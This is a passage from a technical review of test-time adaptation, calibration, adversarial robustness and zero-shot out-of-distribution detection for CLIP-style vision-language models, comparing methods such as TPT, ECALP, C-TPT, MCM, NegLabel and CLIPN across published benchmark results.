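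It seems safer to conclude only that one step of reasonable size is useful, and that after that, improving the views usually takes less compute than adding steps. Huang and colleagues compared plain crops with AugMix on six datasets but ran their other experiments only on ImageNet-A, where choosing good views seems unusually helpful. With plain crops, TPS gained 3.5 points on ImageNet-A but lost half a point on the scene dataset SUN397.

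### How much progress there has been since TPT

Sheng and colleagues conclude that existing methods bring only limited gains over TPT, a 2022 method. Their tables support this for some conditions but not others. The next table gives the average accuracy they report for three versions of CLIP, with the best method in each group.

| Test sets and encoder | CLIP | TPT | Best other episodic method | Best online method |
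|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, ResNet-50 | 40.70 | 43.83 | ZERO, 44.24 | BoostAdapter, 44.86 |
| Natural shifts, ViT-B/32 | 47.84 | 50.55 | ZERO, 53.45 | DMN, 53.93 |
| Natural shifts, ViT-B/16 | 57.20 | 60.80 | ZERO, 62.48 | DMN, 62.52 |
| Fine-grained, ResNet-50 | 55.84 | 57.80 | C-TPT, 57.37 | ECALP, 59.38 |
| Fine-grained, ViT-B/32 | 59.85 | 60.44 | MTA, 61.13 | ECALP, 63.51 |
| Fine-grained, ViT-B/16 | 63.71 | 64.85 | MTA, 64.86 | ECALP, 67.95 |

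Episodic methods have made almost no progress on the fine-grained datasets. On natural shifts, their progress depends on the encoder. ZERO beats TPT by only 0.4 points with ResNet-50 but by 2.9 points with ViT-B/32, which is more than TPT gained over CLIP.

Online methods have made clearer progress on the fine-grained datasets. With ViT-B/16, ECALP beats TPT by 3.1 points, whereas TPT's gain over CLIP was only 1.1. The lead is almost the same in TTABC, at 3.0 points, so this result doesn't depend on one group's code. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, ECALP processed 1,000 ImageNet images in 78 seconds, while TPT took 442 seconds and needed about ten times as much memory. But ECALP uses earlier images, which TPT does not, so an application with only one image can't benefit from these gains.

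Gains over TPT look larger in TTABC, where TPS leads it by 3.1 points on natural shifts, OnZeta by 4.4 on the fine-grained datasets, and DeYO by 9.4 on corrupted images. Part of the first two leads probably comes from better text. In TTA-VLM, where TPS had to start from the single prompt, its lead on natural shifts shrank to 1.0 point. On DTD's textures, TPS scored 46.04% in TTA-VLM and 54.31% in TTABC, where it had the GPT-4 descriptions. On OxfordPets, however, it scored 87.44% in TTA-VLM and only 80.68% in TTABC. Differences this large, in both directions, are hard to attribute to the adaptation step.

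OnZeta's average on the fine-grained datasets also differs between the two benchmarks, at 65.75% in TTA-VLM and 69.39% in TTABC. Huang and colleagues write that they average its predictions over five random orders of the stream. If this means combining five predictions for each image, a system that must answer as images arrive could not do the same. TDA's results in the two benchmarks differ by no more than 0.2 points.

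TTA-VLM contains no corrupted images, so its results don't test DeYO's lead. Methods that adjust normalisation layers are also an older line of work, starting with Tent, which predates TPT. Sheng and colleagues' claim of little progress is therefore fair for methods that adapt to one image with one fixed prompt, especially on specialised subjects, but too broad for the whole field.

Better text prompts can also be combined with adaptation. On DTD, Sheng and colleagues found that using several prompt templates raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.94 points and ZERO's by 3.1. But some online methods lost accuracy with the same templates, so the gains from better prompts and from adaptation may not add up.

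### Gains on SigLIP and fine-tuned models

A method developed for CLIP may not help a different model. Sheng and colleagues also ran the episodic methods on SigLIP. On the fine-grained datasets, TPT raised accuracy by 0.2 points and every other method in the main comparison lowered it, ZERO by 2.5 points. On natural shifts, TPT raised accuracy by 0.9 points, a quarter of its gain on CLIP.

ZERO, however, improved SigLIP's accuracy on natural shifts by an average of 5.1 points, about as much as it improved CLIP's. Most of the gain came from ImageNet-A, a dataset of difficult photographs, where accuracy rose from 45.05% to 61.81%. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.2 on ImageNet-R, and changed by less than 0.1 on sketches.

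The second test used models that had already learned from labelled images. CoOp and MaPLe learn prompts from 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class. TeCoA trains the image encoder on images altered to fool it. The accuracies below are averages over the ten fine-grained datasets. CoOp and TeCoA use ResNet-50, while MaPLe uses ViT-B/16, so accuracies are comparable only within a column.

| Adaptation method | CoOp | MaPLe | TeCoA |
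|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.20 | 64.63 | 36.23 |
| TPT | 57.12 | 65.29 | 35.96 |
| ZERO | 56.02 | 64.35 | 34.53 |
| MTA | 56.84 | 65.43 | 35.70 |
| TDA | 58.43 | 65.86 | 39.95 |
| ECALP | 58.48 | 67.79 | 41.19 |
| DPE | 51.01 | 66.18 | 18.18 |

TPT adds 0.9 points to CoOp but 2.0 to plain CLIP with the same encoder. Huang and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.8 points. Sheng and colleagues suggest that CoOp already corrects some of the errors that TPT would otherwise fix. Among the episodic methods, only RLCF added more than one point to CoOp, and it also uses plain CLIP to evaluate each prediction.

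ECALP gains 3.2 points on MaPLe and 5.0 on TeCoA, so Sheng and colleagues seem too harsh when they say that the online methods also work poorly with fine-tuned models. Their criticism applies better to DPE, which updates text and image reference vectors together. On TeCoA, DPE's accuracy falls to 2.75% on pets and 0.41% on cars, so it can make a working classifier useless. The OnZeta results on TeCoA are identical to the DMN results on every dataset, presumably because of a copying error.

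### Why confidence becomes less reliable

Most adaptation methods widen the gap between CLIP's confidence and its accuracy. The next table uses Sheng and colleagues' results for CLIP ResNet-50. The ImageNet family consists of ImageNet and its four variants with natural distribution shifts.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet family (%) | ECE, ImageNet family (%) | ECE, fine-grained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
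| CLIP | 44.19 | 6.07 | 5.70 |
| TPT | 47.21 | 16.44 | 11.30 |
| C-TPT | 46.24 | 12.01 | 6.61 |
| R-TPT | 47.02 | 15.58 | 11.32 |
| MTA | 47.19 | 20.95 | 12.20 |
| TPS | 47.03 | 36.50 | 21.16 |
| TDA | 45.78 | 11.53 | 9.21 |
| ECALP | 46.06 | 52.95 | 32.21 |

TPT and TPS have almost the same accuracy, but TPS's calibration error is more than twice TPT's.

Entropy minimisation leads to overconfidence because it increases confidence whether or not the prediction is right. With two classes, entropy falls as the larger probability p rises and reaches its minimum at p = 1, so minimising it keeps pushing p up even after p matches the model's actual accuracy.

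Suppose CLIP is 70% confident on each of 100 images and gets 70 right, so its calibration error is zero. A gradient step then raises its confidence to 85% on every image and corrects two mistakes. Accuracy rises to 72%, but the calibration error is now 13 points because confidence rose by 15 points and accuracy by only 2.

Methods without entropy minimisation can also become overconfident. TDA's cache adds to the logits, probably most to the class that CLIP already favours. ECALP's scores are more extreme, with an accuracy of 22.29% and an ECE of 75.79% on ImageNet-A. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 98%.

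Scores with a large ECE can still contain useful information, and a higher temperature may be enough to correct them. In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) tested this on TPT by choosing the temperature from labelled ImageNet images and applying it to other datasets. This lowered the calibration error, so part of TPT's problem is that its scores are on the wrong scale. But choosing the temperature this way requires labels, which test-time adaptation is supposed to do without.

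### Spreading the text features apart

C-TPT tries to prevent overconfidence without labels. Yoon and colleagues compared 80 hand-written prompts and found that some had similar accuracy but very different calibration errors. The prompts with lower errors tended to have text features that were more spread out. Yoon and colleagues measure this spread as the average distance of the text features tₖ from their mean t̄:

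spread = (1/K) Σₖ ‖tₖ − t̄‖

For two text features of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, the spread is 0.50. At 90 degrees, it is 0.71. Among prompts whose accuracy was within 3% of the best on each dataset, the average correlation between spread and ECE was −0.70 for ResNet-50 and −0.76 for ViT-B/16. C-TPT therefore subtracts the spread from TPT's loss:

loss = entropy of the averaged prediction − λ × spread

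The weight λ is 50 on the fine-grained datasets and 20 on natural shifts. One gradient step then has to serve both goals.

It is not obvious why moving the text features apart should lower confidence. The difference between the logits of two classes is f · (t₁ − t₂) / τ, where f is the image vector, so text features that are further apart allow larger differences and more confident predictions. In Yoon and colleagues' plots, the text features from poorly calibrated prompts appear to group together regardless of class, as if the wording of the prompt mattered more than the class name. TPT had a similar effect on the text features. These observations don't quite explain the lower confidence. Another possibility is that the spread term competes with the entropy term for the direction of the single step.

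In Yoon and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and the fine-grained datasets, C-TPT reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from TPT's 11.6% to 5.13%, close to CLIP's 4.43%. Accuracy fell only from 65.0% to 64.8%. On natural distribution shifts, ECE fell from 12.0% to 5.82% and accuracy from 59.9% to 59.6%.

The drop in accuracy is larger in the benchmarks. Sheng and colleagues confirmed that C-TPT is better calibrated than TPT, but with ViT-B/16 they found it 1.5 points less accurate on natural shifts. TPT had gained 3.6 points over CLIP, so C-TPT loses about two fifths of that gain. They also describe C-TPT's loss function as reducing the spread of the text features, when it actually increases the spread.

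In TTABC, C-TPT scored below unadapted CLIP, with 55.62% on natural shifts and 62.67% on the fine-grained datasets. The settings may partly explain this. Huang and colleagues set the weight λ to 50 on all datasets and used the SGD optimiser, whose step grows with the size of the gradient. Yoon and colleagues used AdamW, whose first step is nearly the same size however large λ is. With SGD, a λ of 50 can therefore move the prompt much further than Yoon and colleagues intended. If this explains the low scores, C-TPT is sensitive to the choice of optimiser, which has little to do with its main idea.

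Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025), in *A-TPT*, object that the average spread can be large even if some text features are nearly identical. Take four vectors of length 1 in a plane, two pointing east and two pointing west. Their mean is zero and each is at distance 1 from it, which is the largest possible spread. Four vectors pointing north, east, south and west have the same spread, but no two coincide. A-TPT instead maximises the smallest angle between any two text features, which is 0 degrees in the first arrangement and 90 degrees in the second.

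An earlier method, O-TPT, pushes all text features towards right angles with each other. Ahamed and colleagues point out that this is impossible for ImageNet, because 1,000 vectors cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions. They add, correctly, that with fewer classes the features could be more than 90 degrees apart, but the difference is small unless there are very few classes. Three vectors can all be 120 degrees apart, but the largest angle that all pairs can have is about 96 degrees for the ten classes of EuroSAT and about 91 for the 47 classes of DTD.

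Ahamed and colleagues report that A-TPT has a lower average calibration error than earlier versions of TPT at comparable accuracy, and that it can be better calibrated than unadapted CLIP. Neither benchmark measured A-TPT's calibration, but TTABC measured its accuracy. On natural shifts it was 59.72%, only 0.2 points below TPT. On the fine-grained datasets it was 63.16%, 1.8 points below TPT and 0.6 below CLIP. Huang and colleagues used the original paper's weights, λ = 10 for natural shifts and λ = 80 for the fine-grained datasets, so the larger weight may explain the larger drop in accuracy. A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect would not know which weight to choose.

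Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, found that prompts learned from labelled images also miscalibrate CLIP, making it underconfident on the classes used to train the prompts and overconfident on new ones. They first tried a loss that widens the gap between the correct class and its closest rival during training. This helped on the trained classes but could worsen overconfidence on new ones, since it also widens the gap when the top class is wrong. They therefore added a second loss to preserve the original arrangement of CLIP's text features, by keeping their mean and covariance close to the original values. C-TPT and A-TPT instead push the text features apart.

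### Unknown classes after adaptation

Confidence also matters for detecting images of unknown classes. Sheng and colleagues removed half of each fine-grained dataset's classes from the class list and treated images of those classes as OOD. Using CLIP ResNet-50, they measured how well each episodic method's scores separated known from unknown images.

The average AUROC fell from 66.20% for CLIP to 65.57% for C-TPT, 65.10% for TPS, 64.60% for TPT and 62.08% for RLCF. These drops are small, and AUROC rose on some datasets, such as Caltech101, where C-TPT raised it from 87.20% to 88.30%. Even without adaptation, CLIP is a weak detector here because the known and unknown classes come from the same collection. On aircraft variants its AUROC is 31.04%, so unknown aircraft usually get higher scores than known ones.

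TPS nearly quadruples the calibration error on these datasets but lowers AUROC by only 1.1 points. The two measures can change by such different amounts because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If adaptation raised every confidence but kept the images in the same order, ECE could become much worse while AUROC stayed the same. AUROC falls only when some unknown images come to score higher than known ones. Adaptation thus seems to raise confidence by similar amounts on known and unknown images, but slightly more on the unknown ones. Online methods have the further problem that unknown images in the stream can affect later predictions.

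### Deliberately altered images

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model fail. Sheng and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error and limits the total change after each step. For CLIP ViT-B/16, they took 100 steps and let each colour value change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

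They made all the images by attacking plain CLIP, then gave them to each episodic method. The averages over the ten fine-grained datasets were:

| Method | Accuracy on attacked images (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.82 |
| TPT | 1.92 |
| TPS | 1.99 |
| TTL | 9.78 |
| MTA | 26.05 |
| R-TPT | 37.57 |
| ZERO | 37.68 |

Even the figure for CLIP is probably too high. Nearly all of it comes from the aircraft dataset, where CLIP's reported accuracy under attack is 18.06%. A different version, CLIP ViT-B/32, has exactly that accuracy on unattacked aircraft images, and the other methods' aircraft results also match or nearly match their unattacked ViT-B/32 results. On the remaining nine datasets, CLIP averages 0.02%, TPT 0.03% and ZERO 39.6%.

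ZERO probably does well because it bases its answer on altered views of the image. The attacker has tuned the change in each pixel to the original image, and cropping or flipping disrupts that pattern. TPT instead classifies the original image, which still contains the full attack.

R-TPT is designed to resist such attacks. TPT's loss, the entropy of the averaged prediction, equals the average entropy of the single views plus a term that measures how much they disagree. Lowering this loss also pushes the views towards agreement, which is harmful if the attack has misled most of them. R-TPT lowers only the average entropy of the single views. It then combines their predictions, giving more weight to views that are consistent with the others. ZERO achieves the same accuracy under attack without any gradient step, so combining the views seems to provide most of the protection. Four of the five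 researchers behind TTA-VLM, the source of this comparison, also developed R-TPT, which if anything makes the result more credible.

Sheng and colleagues attacked plain CLIP, so these results do not show that ZERO or R-TPT would withstand an attack aimed at them. They chose plain CLIP because many adaptation methods contain steps that block gradients, such as ZERO's vote. But an attacker could replace the vote with an average of the probabilities across crops and look for an image change that misleads most of the crops at once. Accuracy under such an attack could be much lower than 37.68%.

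Adversarial images can also harm predictions for clean images that arrive later. When Sheng and colleagues mixed them into the stream, five of the eight online variants lost more than one point of accuracy on the clean images. With ResNet-50, TDA's average accuracy fell from 58.05% to 56.45%, still slightly above CLIP's 55.92%, while OnZeta's fell from 57.66% to 55.86%. The largest drops were on EuroSAT, where TDA fell from 33.28% to 23.12% and the single-view version of DMN fell from 35.78% to 14.83%. Sheng and colleagues suspect that the methods store attacked images under the wrong class. Unadapted CLIP stores nothing from earlier images, so its accuracy on the clean images did not change.

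## Recognising unknown classes without training examples

A detector for unknown classes gives each image x a score S(x) and accepts the image as known if the score reaches a threshold γ. CLIP then assigns each accepted image to the most similar known class. Zero-shot detectors compute the score using the names of the known classes, without labelled images of them. They still need some images of known classes to set the threshold, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of them, as in the FPR95 metric.

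Detectors for ordinary classifiers can look for signs that an image is unlike the training data. This doesn't work for CLIP, whose training data may include dalmatians even if the user's list has only boxers. The detector has to check whether any of the listed names fits the image. CLIP's training captions probably included the word "dalmatian" too, so a detector can also compare the image with descriptions that are not on the user's list.

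### The highest softmax probability

Maximum concept matching, or MCM, is the standard baseline. Ming and colleagues introduced it in 2022. Its score is the highest class probability at temperature 1:

S(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ), with τ = 1

As shown earlier, temperature can reverse which of two images looks more certain. For a detector, this can mean ranking an unknown image above a known one, as in this example with three known classes:

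| Image | Similarities | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.300, 0.285, 0.200 | 0.818 | 0.3460 |
| Unknown | 0.250, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.987 | 0.3445 |

The known image might show a dog that could be either a beagle or a boxer. At the low temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the lead of the top class over the runner-up, which is 0.015 for the known image and 0.050 for the unknown one. At temperature 1, the exponentials are nearly straight lines, and the score is approximately

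S(x) ≈ (1/K) · (1 + (s_max − s̄) / τ)

where s_max is the highest similarity and s̄ is the average over all K classes. The top similarity is 0.038 above the average for the known image and 0.033 for the unknown one, so the known image now scores higher. Doubt between two breeds is a problem for classification, but it's no reason to reject the image.

Raising the temperature further moves all the scores towards 1/K but barely changes their order. Ming and colleagues found similar results for temperatures from 0.5 to 100. The scores also depend on the number of classes, so a user who changes the list has to set a new threshold.

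A simpler detector uses the highest similarity without a softmax, but on ImageNet this raised the average FPR95 from MCM's 42.74% to 69.08%. The approximation suggests that this is because some images are fairly similar to every description, which MCM corrects for by comparing the top similarity with the average. When the classes are closely related, however, the average can itself be useful evidence, since a photograph of any cat or dog is probably somewhat similar to every breed in OxfordPets. On that dataset, the highest similarity had an FPR95 of 0.14%, against 1.70% for MCM.

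With ImageNet classes as the known classes, MCM's FPR95 ranged from 30.91% on the species of iNaturalist to 57.77% on Texture. The task is much easier with a narrow list of known classes. With the car models of StanfordCars, FPR95 on the same four OOD sets was 0.08%. Using the larger ViT-L/14 encoder lowered the ImageNet average to 38.17%, and averaging five prompt templates lowered it further to 35.23%.

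Ming and colleagues' harder test has ten known classes, including a Swiss mountain dog and a horse, and 20 unknown ones. Some of the unknown classes are close relatives of known ones, such as a timber wolf and a zebra, but others are not, such as a starfish and a balloon. FPR95 was 5.00%, compared with 0.33% when the same ten known classes were tested against the four usual OOD sets. With the known and unknown classes swapped, it was 12.91%. In Sheng and colleagues' test, where all the known and unknown classes were aircraft variants, CLIP's AUROC was well below chance.

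### What the theory proves

Ming and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, applying the softmax accepts no more unknown images than using the highest similarity alone. They assume that an unknown image has roughly the same similarity to every known class except the top one. More exactly, the second-highest similarity s₂ exceeds the average over all classes but the top one by less than some δ. Let γ be the threshold with the softmax and γ₀ the threshold on the highest similarity. The result holds if

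τ > T, where T = γ(K − 1)(γ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kγ − 1)

The proof starts from the fact that an image passes MCM only if Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s_max) / τ) is less than 1/γ. Because eˣ is at least 1 + x, the top similarity must then exceed the others by a certain total amount:

Σᵢ (s_max − sᵢ) > (K − 1/γ)τ

The assumption limits how much of this total can come from differences among the lower classes, so the top class must have a large enough lead over the second. If τ is greater than T, that lead puts s_max above γ₀, so every unknown image that passes with the softmax also passes without it.

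To check the condition, Ming and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist as unknown. They estimated γ as 0.011, γ₀ as 0.26, δ as 0.03 and s₂ as 0.23, which gives a T of about 0.65, below 1. But this result is sensitive to rounding, because a threshold of 0.0106 also rounds to 0.011 and gives a T of 1.05. The theorem also treats T as a constant, although the similarity s₂, and therefore T, differs between images.

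Raising the temperature τ does not guarantee that the theorem applies, because T rises too. γ has to change with the temperature so that 95% of known images still pass, and as τ rises, γ falls towards 1/K and the denominator Kγ − 1 approaches zero. The assumption also suits an image of a meadow better than one of a wolf, which may be much more similar to many dog breeds than to cars or furniture. Covering such images takes a larger δ, which also raises T. The experiments are better evidence for the softmax than the proof is. On the same test, using the softmax at temperature 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points.

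### Looking at parts of the image

MCM compares the class names with one vector for the whole image. A photograph of a stretcher usually also shows people, and their presence can make that vector less similar to "stretcher". Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score for the best match in any part of the image. They skip the step in which CLIP pools its regions into one vector, and use CLIP's existing projection to make each region's local feature comparable with text. ViT-B/16 has 14 × 14 = 196 regions. The new score is

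S_GL(x) = S(x) + w · max over regions r and classes i of pᵣ(i)

where pᵣ(i) is the softmax probability of class i for region r at temperature 1, and w is the weight of the local score.

The same group tested both detectors with w = 1 while developing LoCoOp, which learns prompts from a few labelled images. Miyai and colleagues reported the following results with ImageNet as the list of known classes:

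| OOD set | MCM, FPR95 (%) | GL-MCM, FPR95 (%) | MCM, AUROC (%) | GL-MCM, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.94 | 15.18 | 94.61 | 96.71 |
| SUN | 37.67 | 30.42 | 92.56 | 93.09 |
| Places | 44.76 | 38.85 | 89.76 | 89.90 |
| Texture | 57.91 | 57.93 | 86.10 | 83.63 |
| Reported average | 42.82 | 35.47 | 90.76 | 90.83 |

The four FPR95 values for GL-MCM actually average 35.60%, but the discrepancy hardly matters. The two detectors' averages were the earlier example of FPR95 and AUROC disagreeing. GL-MCM's FPR95 is about a sixth lower than the other detector's, but its AUROC is almost the same because small gains on three datasets offset a loss on Texture.

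The local score probably helps most with known images whose object is small or appears alongside others. These images have some of the lowest MCM scores, so raising their scores allows a higher threshold, which lowers FPR95. But the local score also raises the scores of unknown images in which one region resembles a known class. AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate over all acceptance rates for known images, so if two detectors have equal AUROC and one is clearly better at 95% acceptance, the other is almost certainly better at some lower rates. A user willing to reject a fifth of known images to catch more unknown ones should therefore compare the detectors at 80% acceptance.

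A weight of 0.5 gave better averages on ImageNet, with an FPR95 of 35.25% and an AUROC of 91.51%. The local score alone did badly, with an FPR95 of 73.59% and an AUROC of 73.73%, perhaps because 196 regions offer many chances for an accidental match. The right weight also depends on whether the user wants to accept images that contain both known and unknown objects. If only boxer is on the list, GL-MCM tends to accept a photograph of a boxer beside a dalmatian when w is large and reject it when w is small. Miyai and colleagues used w = 1 for COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, because each of their known images also contained an unknown object. GL-MCM lowered FPR95 there from 73.96% to 62.21%, which is still poor.

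It is less clear why GL-MCM fails to help on Texture with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. With the ResNet-50 version, the pattern was reversed, and GL-MCM lowered FPR95 on Texture from 60.00% to 46.12% but did not improve it on iNaturalist. The cause must therefore lie partly in the encoder, not just in the images.

### Teaching CLIP to say "no"

An unknown image that is close to one known class and far from the rest can get a high MCM score. For example, if the known classes are one dog breed and many vehicles, an image of a wolf will be much more similar to the dog class than to the vehicles. Comparing the image with a prompt such as "not a dog" would help, but CLIP handles negation badly. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared pictures of dogs and cats with prompts such as "a photo without the dog" and found that CLIP failed to match them correctly.

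CLIPN therefore adds a second text encoder for negated descriptions. It starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and learns from images with captions, while the image encoder and the original text encoder stay frozen. The wording of the negation consists partly of learned vectors, like the context in CoOp. Let f be an image's vector, g the text feature of a caption and g_no the feature of its negation. CLIPN computes the probability that the negation fits better:

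p_no = exp(f · g_no / τ) / (exp(f · g / τ) + exp(f · g_no / τ))

One loss lowers p_no for the image's own caption and raises it for the captions of other images in the batch. Another loss pushes g and g_no apart. At test time, CLIPN finds the most similar known class and rejects the image if p_no for that class is above one half, so this rule needs no threshold set using known images. A second rule uses the negated descriptions to shrink all the known-class probabilities and assigns a probability to an extra "unknown" class.

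Suppose a wolf has a similarity of 0.25 to "boxer" and 0.26 to its learned negation. At temperature 0.01, p_no is 0.73, so CLIPN rejects the wolf, however dissimilar it is to the other known classes. In practice, the negation may not be more similar to the wolf. During training, the captions that do not fit an image come from other images in the batch. Most of these are presumably about something quite different, so the training data contains many mismatches like a beach paired with a caption about a dog, but few like a wolf paired with that caption.

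On ImageNet and the four usual OOD sets, CLIPN had an FPR95 of 31.10% and an AUROC of 93.10%. Wang and colleagues report that its FPR95 was 11.64 points lower than that of the best competing method, which matches the gap to Ming and colleagues' published result for MCM. Part of that gap may come from the underlying model, because MCM used OpenAI's CLIP while CLIPN started from an OpenCLIP model trained on a different collection of images. CLIPN is zero-shot only in the sense that it needs no images of the known classes. As *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) points out, it requires extra training on the CC-3M collection of captioned images, although one training run serves many different class lists.

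He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models*, object that "not a boxer" is too broad. It applies to wolves, meadows and teapots, so the learned negation can pick up features that overlap with known classes or mislead the detector. They prefer negations that separate neighbouring classes, such as "no striped fur" to distinguish a wolf from a tiger. But they warn that CLIP's text encoder may not capture the negation, and their method needs labelled training images to correct this.

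### Words for what is not on the list

A detector can avoid negation by naming other things that the image might show. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, do this with NegLabel, which adds thousands of "negative" words to the list. It takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and measures how far each word's text feature is from those of the known classes. It then keeps the 10,000 most distant words. The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the known classes:

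S(x) = Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) / (Σᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ / τ))

Here sᵢ is the image's similarity to known class i, nⱼ is its similarity to negative word j, and τ is 0.01. The score adds up the probabilities of all the known classes, so an image split between beagle and boxer still has most of its probability on known classes, and the low temperature does not cause the problem it causes in MCM. With 10,000 negative words, some will match an image of a known class by accident. NegLabel therefore splits the words into groups, computes a score with each group and averages the scores, so that one accidental match affects only its own group's score.

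NegLabel reached an FPR95 of 25.40% and an AUROC of 94.21% on the usual ImageNet test, without training. Jiang and colleagues explain its success with a simple model in which each negative word matches a known image with probability p₁ and an unknown image with a higher probability p₂, independently of the other words. With p₁ = 0.01, p₂ = 0.02 and 100 words, the average number of matches is 1 for known images and 2 for unknown ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, so the counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 words, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are 10 and 14, so the counts hardly overlap. In practice, matches are not independent, since an image that matches "meadow" probably also matches "pasture", so the true benefit of more words must be smaller than in this model.

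The model also depends on p₂ being higher than p₁, which is doubtful for an unknown class close to a known one. Suppose boxer and pug are the only known classes and "forest" is the only negative word. The last column shows what happens if "wolf" is added as a second negative word.

| Photograph | Boxer | Pug | "Forest" | "Wolf" | Score with "forest" | Score with both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
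| Clear boxer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blurred boxer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.754 |
| Forest | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

NegLabel easily rejects the forest but accepts the wolf unless "wolf" is among the negative words. It probably won't be, because NegLabel deliberately leaves out words close to the known classes. Such words would also take probability away from known images, such as the blurred boxer. This trade-off doesn't arise with the usual OOD sets, because distant words describe their plants, scenes and textures well.

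NegLabel can still keep a word that is close to a few known classes, because it uses the 5th percentile of the word's distances to all the known classes. For ImageNet, that is roughly the distance to the 50th closest of 1,000 classes. "Jackal" is presumably close to more than a hundred dog breeds, so it would rank low. "Lyre" is close to only "harp" and a few other instruments, so it is more likely to be kept. An unknown class may therefore be easiest to detect if it resembles only a few known ones.

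### Labels proposed by language models

A detector can use a language model to suggest likely unknown classes instead of searching a dictionary for them. Older methods trained a caption generator to name what each test image showed, but the generated names could repeat known classes. Ming and colleagues give the example of an image of a bird in a tree, where "bird" is already a known class. If the generator proposes "bird" again, the two copies split the probability, and this known image gets a score of about 0.5. Ming and colleagues filter out such duplicates.

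Newer methods propose the labels in advance. To find unknown objects within an image, *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to suggest negative labels and compares each one with every known label. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. Its method, MM-OOD, has separate procedures for unknown classes close to the known ones and for distant ones.

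For unknown classes that resemble known ones, MM-OOD picks the most typical photograph of each known class, the one whose CLIP vector is nearest to the class average. It shows LLaVA this photograph with the class name and asks for similar classes that are not on the list of known classes. Given a photograph of a boxer dog, LLaVA might propose "wolf", the word that NegLabel excludes. The method needs photographs sorted by class, so it is not strictly zero-shot.

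Showing LLaVA images of known classes worked badly for distant unknown classes, because the labels it proposed were too close to the known ones. MM-OOD instead groups the known classes into broad categories and prompts for a label outside them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then generates a picture of that label, which LLaVA uses to propose the final labels.

The score is the highest known-class probability minus a quarter of the highest probability among the proposed labels, at temperature 1. For the clear boxer and the wolf in the table above, the scores are 0.269 and 0.245 if LLaVA proposes "wolf". If it proposes only "forest", they are 0.272 and 0.258, so the gap falls from 0.024 to 0.013. The method can help with close unknowns, but only if the language model proposes the right labels. A user also has to choose between the two procedures before knowing what kind of unknown image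 will arrive.

Xu and colleagues tested distant unknowns with birds, cars, food and pets as the known classes. Across these four lists, the average FPR95 was 5.84% for MCM, 1.65% for EOE (an earlier method that uses a text-only prompt) and 1.43% for MM-OOD. The highest similarity without a softmax, which needs no extra labels, achieved 1.59%, so these tests are too easy to show much about what the language model contributes. MM-OOD's clearest gain was on food, where its FPR95 was 1.12%, compared with 2.22% for EOE. Ming and colleagues' own results for MCM are better than Xu and colleagues', averaging 2.68% on the same four lists.

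### Scores from earlier layers

All these detectors use the output of CLIP's last layer. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that earlier layers can add useful information, even though hardly any of them, used alone, is a better detector than the last layer. They choose a set of layers that always includes the last, pass each layer's output through CLIP's final projection, compute an MCM score for each, and average the scores.

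To choose the layers, the method computes the averaged scores of a set of unlabelled known images for each possible combination of layers and makes a histogram for each. It keeps the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, meaning the scores of known images are most concentrated. This needs no unknown images, but the criterion is indirect, since a layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and be useless for detection.

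The next table compares the published results for ViT-B/16, averaged over the four usual OOD sets, with ImageNet's classes as the known classes. CLIPN starts from a different model than the other methods.

| Method | What it adds to the class names | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Nothing | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| GL-MCM, w = 0.5 | Local features | 35.25 | 91.51 |
| CLIPN | A trained encoder for negations | 31.10 | 93.10 |
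| Intermediate layers | Scores from earlier layers | 30.70 | 93.54 |
| NegLabel | 10,000 negative words | 25.40 | 94.21 |

The effect of using intermediate layers varied widely between datasets, which the average does not show. In Meza De la Jara and colleagues' tests, FPR95 on Texture fell from 57.34% to 25.51%, perhaps because earlier layers retain more information about surfaces and patterns. On SUN it rose from 37.41% to 45.58%, while on Places, which also consists of scenes, it fell from 43.67% to 35.71%. With ViT-B/32, FPR95 fell on all four datasets, and the average dropped from 45.61% to 29.01%.

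The improvement also depends on the model. CLIP's layers carry fairly different information but often agree on the top class, so averaging them can remove errors without much conflict. Two newer image-text models, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, did not improve as reliably. Their layers agree less often, and SigLIP 2 spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes at every layer, so averaging helps little. The best combination of layers also changed with the list of known classes, so a user who switches lists has to choose both the layers and the threshold again.

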